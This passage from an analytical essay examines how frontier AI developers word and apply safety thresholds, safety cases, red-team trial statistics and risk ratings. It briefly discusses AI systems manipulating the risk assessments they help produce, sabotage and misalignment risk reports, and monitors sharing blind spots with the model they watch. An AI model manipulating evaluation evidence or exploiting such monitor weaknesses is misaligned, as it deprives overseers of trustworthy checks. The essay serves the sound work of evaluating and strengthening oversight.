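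OpenAI defines its tiers for cyberattacks with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets", though it calls the tiers "measurable thresholds". Under its framework, the company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, which is more useful because it gives a later reviewer something definite to check.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its first threshold for biological and similar weapons on expected harm. A model reaches the threshold if, in reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, so a reviewer has to assess both. The precision of such a criterion depends mostly on how clearly the reference scenarios are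 defined.

### A "strong argument"

For safeguards, Anthropic names the actors and the harm at each threshold, and recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely. For non-novel weapons, the actors are individual users and relatively small teams, and the argument has to cover use of the company's products and theft of the model. For automated research, the actors also include malicious employees, up to the chief executive, and teams backed by the most capable states.

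This specifies what the argument must prove, but not how strong it must be. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's risk reports. Anthropic had approved the argument in its February report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

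The standard is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. But the standard becomes a commitment if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development until it has a strong argument.

The wording on evidence is stricter in one respect. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might be able to manipulate its results. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage, including a careful analysis of whether key evidence is suspect. The same problem arose in the payroll example, where the auditor had to test the system that produced the summaries before relying on the officer who read them.

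### Ambiguities found and repaired

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds in 2026, and the changes show which parts of a criterion tend to fail. In February, it set its threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It first revised this in April, clarifying that the threshold referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity.

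The gap between the two readings is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which capability depends on computing power and better algorithms. Finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments, so speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor requires multiplying labor by the square of that factor. In Anthropic's illustration, the ninefold gain of a normal year comes from tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the pace of progress would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one and requires about nine times the labor.

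By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth. A company that applied the criterion to productivity would declare a crossing when productivity doubled, but progress doubles only when productivity reaches about 9 times its normal level. Larkfield surveys researchers on how much the model speeds up their own work, which is a question about productivity, but its threshold is for progress. An average answer of 4 would mean progress at about 1.5 times the normal rate, the lower boundary of "near". Cotra stresses that such estimates are very uncertain, and that sustaining a faster pace takes still more labor as the easier discoveries run out.

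The second repair, in May, concerned novel chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the wording of February with that of the current version.

| Part | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| Baseline | none in the wording | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
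| Harm | damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | damage comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Degree | "significantly help" | replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to dissemination |

The new version is more precise in every row, and it is stricter in some cases and looser in others. A model that could replace the specialist throughout, for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that greatly helped design an even worse weapon, but didn't help disperse it, would arguably have crossed only the old one.

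In July, Anthropic revised the research threshold again after someone raised a case that the wording had not settled, in which AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The current wording requires the pace of progress to double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On December 2, Anthropic still listed this version, 3.4, as current.

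The wording was first seriously tested in November. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the company had already crossed the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true. The wording applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling, and the company based its determination on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Even after two revisions of the threshold, readers told that it "has been met" still can't tell whether this describes a model or a forecast.

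Allowing forecasts makes sense because benchmark results come in after the research that produced them, but it also makes the conclusion harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Repairing a criterion shortly before a decision also carries a risk, because the new wording may change the result. The July revision took effect a week before the date to which Anthropic's August risk report applied, and METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by then. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that result, and it published the change and its reason. Even so, whenever a developer rewrites a criterion close to a decision, its reviewers should apply the old and new wording to the same file and publish both answers, so that readers can see whether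 the wording changed the decision.

### When the evidence does not settle the question

Every criterion has a default rule for unclear cases, whether or not anyone has written it down. If a panel can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold and approves it because nobody proved that it had, the default is to approve.

Suppose Larkfield reviews 1,000 files, 100 of them for models past the threshold. Of those 100, 60 appear to be past the threshold, 35 are unclear, and 5 look safe. Of the other 900, 18 appear to be past the threshold, 270 are unclear, and 612 look safe. The panel's readings are the same in both rows of the table below, and only the default differs.

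| Default for unclear files | Crossings missed | Harmless models escalated | Chance that an approved model is past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 4.3% |
| Treat as crossed | 5 of 100 | 288 of 900 | 0.8% |

The panel catches 60% of crossings under the first default and 95% under the second. At 60%, its review cannot reliably tell even whether a model is past the threshold. Switching to the second default prevents 35 wrong approvals but adds 270 needless escalations, so it is worthwhile if a wrong approval is at least eight times as bad as a needless escalation. A wrong approval is surely that bad when the model might help someone start an epidemic.

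Developers have used the cautious default. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI likewise reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. However, OpenAI describes this as past practice, and a commitment to do the same in future would be more useful.

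In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This promise made a wrong judgment about the threshold less harmful, because Anthropic would publish the report either way.

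The cautious default works badly when it decides nearly every case. If a company's tests become so easy that they can't rule anything out, the panel will treat each new model as past the threshold, and its escalations will be no more informative than the alarmed panel's. OpenAI's group can request more evidence, but such a request only postpones the problem unless the criterion also sets how long the panel may wait and what happens when that time runs out.

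### Rules, standards and suitable criteria

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide beforehand which speeds are unlawful, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to apply them or predict how a court will. Rules therefore tend to be better for situations that come up often and resemble one another, and standards for rare and varied ones.

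As an invented example, suppose a detailed rule takes 300 days of expert work to write and 10 days to apply in each review, while a standard takes 20 days to write and 50 to apply. The rule requires less total work only after seven reviews. If a company carries out four reviews a year and the rule's tests go out of date within a year, the rule will be outdated before it saves any work.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said its most accurate tests changed so often that having its board approve them beforehand was impractical. Predefined tests could also miss new risks, or signal danger when a model was still well short of it. Anthropic also dropped its fixed safety margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.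 It later stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

Critics reply that a vague standard doesn't bind a developer, because nobody can show that the developer has broken it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, called the October 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced precise commitments with qualitative ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives the 2026 rewrite a more mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

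Anthropic's first year under its policy offers evidence both for and against setting specific requirements instead of asking only for a strong argument. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that the delay had made them better, so the rule was too rigid in that case. But Anthropic could report the lapse only because there was a deadline. It also disclosed a more serious problem, that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, and it could report this only because the policy had a specific requirement.

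Kaplow also observed that a standard can turn into a rule as courts decide cases and publish their reasons. Published safety reviews could make "strong" and "sufficiently" more precise in the same way if readers could see the facts behind the reviews, but at present they often can't. According to Cotra, METR said that most of the evidence it had found most informative about Anthropic's acceleration was redacted.

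International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) governs accountants' engagements on matters other than historical accounts, such as a company's report on its environmental record. Before accepting the work, the accountant must establish that the criteria for the review are suitable, which means they have five qualities. Relevant criteria help the intended readers make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The criteria must also be neutral, meaning free from bias, and understandable.

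"Sufficiently minimize" is relevant, and anyone can understand it in a general way, but it is weak on reliability, which in practice means the repeatability that Cohen's kappa measures. The three-month deadline for tests was reliable but less relevant. Any two reviewers would agree that Anthropic had missed it, but a lapse of three days is little evidence of danger. Neutrality is a concern whenever the company that wants to release a model also writes the criterion and can revise it.

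### Larkfield's criterion, rewritten

Under Larkfield's original criterion, a model needed stronger safeguards if it "could double the pace of AI progress". In the better version below, the words that still need judgment are in italics.

> Larkfield needs stronger safeguards in place before dangerous abilities start to arrive faster than its staff can test for them. The panel therefore treats a model as past the threshold if (1) Larkfield's researchers, using the model and all their other tools, *would* raise aggregate capability at least twice as fast over the next twelve months as they did on average from 2021 to 2024, and (2) it is *plausible* that automated research accounts for *much* of the increase. The panel measures capability on the index named in the annex. Before relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, it converts them into a rate of progress using the formula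 in the annex. It ignores any test on which the previous model already scored above 95%. If the model could have influenced a piece of evidence, the panel checks it against an *independent* source. If the panel cannot *rule out* that the model is past the threshold, it may ask for more evidence once. If it still cannot rule this out 30 days later, it treats the model as past the threshold.

The actor is now Larkfield's own research staff, and the baseline is a fixed set of years. The first sentence states the harm, so the panel can reason from it in cases the drafters didn't foresee. A factor of two replaces the degree word. The index or the formula could still be the wrong choice, but every panel will use the same ones.

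Among the words in italics, "rule out" matters most. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. If "rule out" requires the whole interval to be below 2, a model with that estimate counts as past the threshold. If it requires only the central estimate to be below 2, a panel could approve a model at 1.97. Larkfield should write the whole-interval requirement into the criterion, because using only the central estimate would undo most of the protection the default rule provides.

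"Plausible" and "much" can stay loosely defined with little risk, since a generous reading of either leads to more escalation. "Independent" is riskier to leave loose, because a second test that the same model helped to write may look independent when it isn't, so the panel will have to ask how the staff produced each test. To judge "would", the panel has to forecast a year's research from a survey, some tests and a trend line.

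## Splitting the judgment into claims, some of which can be measured

Suppose Larkfield's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Larkfield may release it only if the panel signs another statement, "The safeguards are adequate." No single test can support such a broad claim, and two reviewers who disagree about it may struggle to find out why. A safety case splits the claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can reject one while accepting the rest, and the disagreement is easier to locate.

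Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain in the 1970s. An official committee had found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Britain began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their own controls, and later extended this requirement to offshore oil platforms and railways.

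### A small safety case

Larkfield's safety case has four claims. The first three resemble claims that OpenAI suggests for protection against malicious users. The fourth is about the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model.

| Claim | What Larkfield can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with weapons, even when users try to trick it | share of testers' attacks that succeed, and the hours each success takes | whether attackers will find a trick that no tester tried |
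| Monitors catch dangerous answers that get through | share of planted conversations caught, and the time until staff block the account | how much a user could learn before then |
| Only trustworthy customers have access to the model's full biological abilities | number of false accounts that testers manage to open | whether a customer with a real name has bad intentions |
| Nobody can steal the weights | results of trial break-ins, and the time taken to fix known flaws | whether a foreign intelligence service could get in |

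Each measurement covers less than the claim beside it. The gap is largest for the third claim, because identity checks can establish who a customer is but reveal little about what the customer intends.

The four claims also support the conclusion only if they cover every plausible route to the harm. Safety cases often list such a condition separately, as a side-claim. Suppose Larkfield also sells the model through a cloud company that doesn't run Larkfield's monitors. Even if all four claims were true of Larkfield's own service, the safeguards would still be inadequate. Larkfield can't test for a missing route by attacking the routes it has listed, so this side-claim has no number.

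### Numerical thresholds under a qualitative conclusion

OpenAI uses numbers in both of its sign-offs. For capabilities, it runs automated tests that approximate a dangerous ability and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff use the best tools available to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High level, but it can still ask for laboratory studies or an outside evaluation.

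OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen and match safeguards to each. They then choose a way to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. The group receives a report on the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

OpenAI gives examples of suitable measurements, such as how many accounts a tester can open without detection, but it doesn't give required values or a formula for combining the results. The group could accept a monitor that narrowly misses its threshold because another safeguard makes up for it, or reject a set of safeguards that all pass because the staff left out a route to the harm. The thresholds make the individual findings more repeatable, but two groups could still combine the same findings differently.

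### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers attack Larkfield's model 300 times and never get any help with a weapon. If each attack has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

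If more than 1% of such attacks worked, at least 95% of tests like this one would have produced a success. The test is therefore precise to a success rate of about 1%, in the same sense that a manager's review is precise to $1 million. When no attack succeeds, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

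An attacker can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. The test therefore can't rule out that an attacker as persistent as the testers would get through. Whether that matters depends on the second claim, since a monitor may catch the attacker long before the 300th attempt.

Independent trials are also hard to achieve. If the testers had only ten methods and tried thirty wordings of each, the wordings of one method might all succeed or fail together. Larkfield would then have, in effect, ten trials, and the bound would be about 26%. The panel should ask how many different methods the testers used before it accepts the figure of 1%.

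Even 300 different attacks support a bound only for attacks like those the testers tried. A real attacker doesn't pick at random from the testers' list and may spend a month on a single new method, so it helps to record how much effort each success took, as OpenAI suggests. "Three experts failed after 200 hours each" is more useful than a percentage for judging the risk from a determined attacker, although a fourth expert might still succeed.

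### Combining confidence across claims

Once the panel has judged each claim, it still has to judge the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, and the panel is 95% sure of each. The panel should then be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of every claim. These percentages are degrees of belief, whereas the 95% in the clean test was the rate at which a testing procedure would reveal a problem of a given size.

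If the claims aren't independent, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because their 5% chances of being false then add up to 50%. It is 95% if the claims are all true or all false together, for instance because they depend on the same assumption.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried such a calculation on part of a safety case for a frontier AI system in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They used Assurance 2.0, computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for specific reasons it might be wrong. They attach probabilities only after these checks, following Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022).

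The safety case is an argument that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so part of the argument is that the developer would notice a new kind and take the model offline within seven days. This part depends on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the model offline within one more day.

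Purely as an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned these claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% given their evidence. They also assigned probabilities between 70% and 90% to four side-claims. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 17%. The more cautious method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts instead, which is safe even when the claims are not independent. The seven doubts total 150%, so this method gives a confidence of zero.

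The inputs were invented, so neither result is evidence of how safe any real system is. The more informative finding is that 95% confidence in this fragment alone would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts could justify such figures for events that haven't happened yet, and the full safety case has many more elements.

They also give reasons to distrust the total even when the inputs are reasonable. The three claims are not really independent, because the same budget and the same people may support all three. The total also falls when an author adds a necessary claim that had gone unstated, even if the author is 98% sure of it and the argument is now more complete. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers correct for this by hand, but then the total depends partly on how generous the reviewer is.

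For these reasons, Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figure is useful mainly for comparisons. In their example, resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about taking the model offline would raise it only to 20%. If both take the same effort, the developer should start with the monitoring. That ranking is more trustworthy than the 17% because the other five probabilities multiply both results equally, so even large errors in them wouldn't change the order.

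A developer that wants an absolute probability can put it in the claim, for example "the chance of cyber harm above $1 billion is at most 1%". The safety case must then include an argument for the 1%, with evidence about how often attacks occur and succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach where possible.

### Layers of protection

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because neither accounts for why an argument has several claims. Some claims describe layers of protection, any one of which may be enough. For example, reviewers might be 95% sure that testing has ruled out a software fault and 90% sure that a separate analysis has. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the reviewers' combined confidence is 99.5%, which is higher than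 their confidence in either method.

Other claims must all be true, and for these it is right to multiply the confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day example in this group. The probability for each later step already assumes that the earlier steps worked, so multiplying the three probabilities gives the exact probability that all three steps work.

Larkfield's safety case has both kinds. Refusals, monitoring and access limits are layers, since a malicious customer has to get past all three. Securing the weights is not another layer, because a thief could run the model without monitoring or access limits and retrain it to stop refusing. Suppose the panel is 90% sure that refusals would be enough on their own, 90% sure that monitoring would be, and 80% sure that access limits would be. It is also 95% sure that the weights are secure and 90% sure that the safety case covers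 every route.

| How the panel treats the first three claims | Confidence in "safeguards adequate" |
|---|---|
| All three have to be true | 55% |
| Layers that share the same weakness | 77% |
| Layers that fail independently | 85% |

The panel's five judgments are the same in every row. The difference between the last two rows matters most in practice, because a disguised request that fools the model may also fool a monitor built from a similar model. Larkfield can test this by running the monitor on the requests that the model wrongly answered. If the monitor catches 95% of all planted conversations but only 40% of the ones the model wrongly answered, the two layers share a weakness, and the panel should not multiply the doubts.

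When each claim covers a separate part of the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in the claims, weighted by the size of each part. Their example has two hazards and three cases. The first hazard alone makes up 60% of the risk, the second alone makes up 30%, and everything else, such as both hazards at once, makes up 10%. Reviewers are 90%, 95% and 80% sure, respectively, that the system handles these cases, so the average is 90.5%. This method is reasonable for accidents, where the cases arise with roughly those odds, but it is a poor fit for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the weakest point. If the safeguards count as adequate only when they handle all three cases, confidence in them can't be higher than 80%.

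### Criticism of the numbers, and the replies

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most of the inventors had supported their methods with one worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed some of the inputs and checked whether the results were still plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Of the remaining three, they had no worked example to reproduce for two, and the example for the third wasn't suited to changing the inputs.

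In one counterexample, cutting the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Other methods let many strong claims hide a weak one. With averaging, an author can also raise the result by dividing the argument differently. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

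Graydon and Holloway found little empirical support for the methods. In one experiment, researchers compared a method's results with the judgments of 31 master's students, but they used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody had measured whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

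Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples depend on applying arithmetic to arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer whose list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete would stop at the logical check without calculating anything. Their own formula is also more sensitive to doubts about the list, giving 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9% and 76.5% when it is 85%. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole.

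The reply works for extreme cases but is less convincing for moderate ones. Suppose nineteen claims deserve 95% and one deserves 65%. A reviewer makes a yes-or-no judgment on whether the weak claim passes the logical check, and if it passes, an equal-weighted average is still 93.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities can help here by prompting reviewers to look again at claims that only just passed. That is true if reviewers read all twenty figures, but an executive who sees only the average will miss the weak claim. The reply also consists of argument and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

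Many practitioners share the doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, report that practitioners are sceptical that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". Bloomfield and Rushby hope to persuade them by using the number only to supplement the logical check and the search for objections.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

A single number can also mislead when it isn't a combination of several others. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a numerical safety margin. Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvements in method. Anthropic wanted the tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, so it aimed for a sixfold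 buffer, meaning that a model that only just triggered a test would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer was sensible. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still have a 1.5-fold margin. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later illustration, the buffer would cover about ten months of growth.

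Anthropic's test for autonomous abilities triggered if a model passed half the tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic called this 50% threshold conservative and said it had chosen it to implement the buffer. But to know that 50% corresponded to a factor of six in effective compute, Anthropic needed to know how quickly scores rise with effective compute and what score a dangerous model would get. Nobody had built such a model, so its score had to be a guess.

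In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. In the area where it had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

If the true buffer had been three, a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could have passed the dangerous level before the next. If a model did trigger a test, but Anthropic's analysis showed that the buffer was larger than six and the model was not close to dangerous, the policy also let the company write new tests, update the policy and resume training. The test schedule and the rule for resuming training therefore both relied on a quantity that Anthropic could not measure with confidence.

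The 1% bound from the clean test comes with a sample size and an error rate, so a reviewer can recalculate it and challenge its assumptions. Anthropic's six had neither a sample size nor an error rate, and reviewers could have more easily checked a less exact claim, such as "the model still fails most tasks that take an expert two to eight hours".

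## Risk words and reviewers' probability estimates

AI developers mostly use words to describe the risk that remains after a review. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by Anthropic's models and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

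Risk words have an order, since "very low" is clearly below "low". But a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

### What Anthropic's ratings mean

Anthropic used the ratings in February without attaching probabilities to them, and it used them inconsistently. It gave automated research an overall rating of "very low", but elsewhere in the same chapter it considered the risk "low for the time being". It also summed up all four threats as "low". "Low" may include "very low", or the two may be separate levels. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of the harm.

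The phrase "very low but not negligible" dates back at least to a 2025 report on sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant by this that its models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

The definitions section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment into kinds, such as known and unknown, or pervasive and context-dependent. None of the definitions sets a level of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each definition in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, doesn't think a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" exists.

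In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, its new name for the sabotage threat, to "low". It also raised its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* presented the change in the misalignment rating as an increase in risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, however, that Anthropic explained the change by citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

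Readers could therefore interpret the change in at least three ways. The new models might be more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic might be less sure of its reasoning. Or the February ratings might have been too low, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic later reclassified a February risk as "low". Anthropic had also kept the same word when it judged that the risk had risen. In April, it rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of that model's system card.

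Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, for example by poisoning the training data, as "low". If that risk is part of the total, the total can't be "very low", because a sum of risks is at least as large as each part. Anthropic could answer that "low" includes "very low", or that it had left engineered misalignment out of the total. If Anthropic had given numbers, readers could have checked whether the ratings were consistent.

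Uncertainty can still justify a higher rating. If a panel is 90% sure of its argument, and puts the risk at 0.1% if the argument holds and 5% if it fails, its overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is about six times the risk if the argument holds, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The move from "very low" to "low" may reflect a calculation like this, but readers can't tell from the words whether the risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

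### Attaching numbers to words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed on an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility", but they meant different probabilities by the phrase. Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

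In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed assigning numerical probabilities to a few phrases. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues objected that numbers made estimates seem more exact than they were. US intelligence agencies eventually adopted a similar scale, which is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has its own scale. The table shows the lower end of each.

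| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly not": 2–12% | "almost no chance": 1–5% | "exceptionally unlikely": below 1% |
| "probably not": 20–40% | "very unlikely": 5–20% | "very unlikely": below 10% |
| | "unlikely": 20–45% | "unlikely": below 33% |

American intelligence analysts, who follow Directive 203, call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while climate scientists call it "unlikely". Neither group's scale was designed for catastrophes. Under Directive 203, a 4% chance that a model helps to cause a pandemic would count as "almost no chance", and the scale has no term for a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

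The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is. Anthropic stated the two separately in its February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it could have rated misalignment "very low, with less confidence than before", but it changed the risk word instead, and Axios reported that the risk had gone up.

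People tend to misread risk words even when they can look up the definitions. Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 climate report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside the word in each sentence. People tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. Printing the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the definitions. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Defining "very low" in a definitions section would therefore help, but Anthropic should also print the range next to the rating every time.

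Vague words also make it hard to follow an argument with several steps. Anthropic's August claim that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed rests on four subclaims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". For example, the evidence for each "unlikely" subclaim might alone move a reader from even odds to a 30% chance of such misalignment, and the evidence for each "somewhat unlikely" one to 40%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they would reduce the chance to about 7.5%, which is "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale. If all four reflect the same experience with earlier models, the chance would stay near 30%, which is "unlikely" on that scale.

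### What rounding costs

Even a well-defined word loses information because it covers a range of probabilities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded each of 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics to the middle of a category such as "very unlikely", then compared the accuracy of the rounded forecasts with that of the originals.

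One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster assigns a 6% probability to many events and 6% of them happen, the average score is 0.0564. Rounding 6% to 12.5%, the midpoint of the "very unlikely" range on the intelligence scale, raises the score to 0.0606, about 7% worse.

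Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra detail in the original numbers was informative. Rounding to three broad categories reduced accuracy much more than rounding to seven narrower ones, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than words allow, but the tournament asked about events such as elections and treaties, whose outcomes were soon known, so the forecasters could learn from their results. Many of the probabilities were also well above 1%. The study doesn't show that anybody can tell a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a 1% chance.

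### The survey behind "very low"

In Anthropic's February rating for automated research, reviewers collected their evidence on too coarse a scale. Under the rules in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model crossed the capability threshold if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling out this ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

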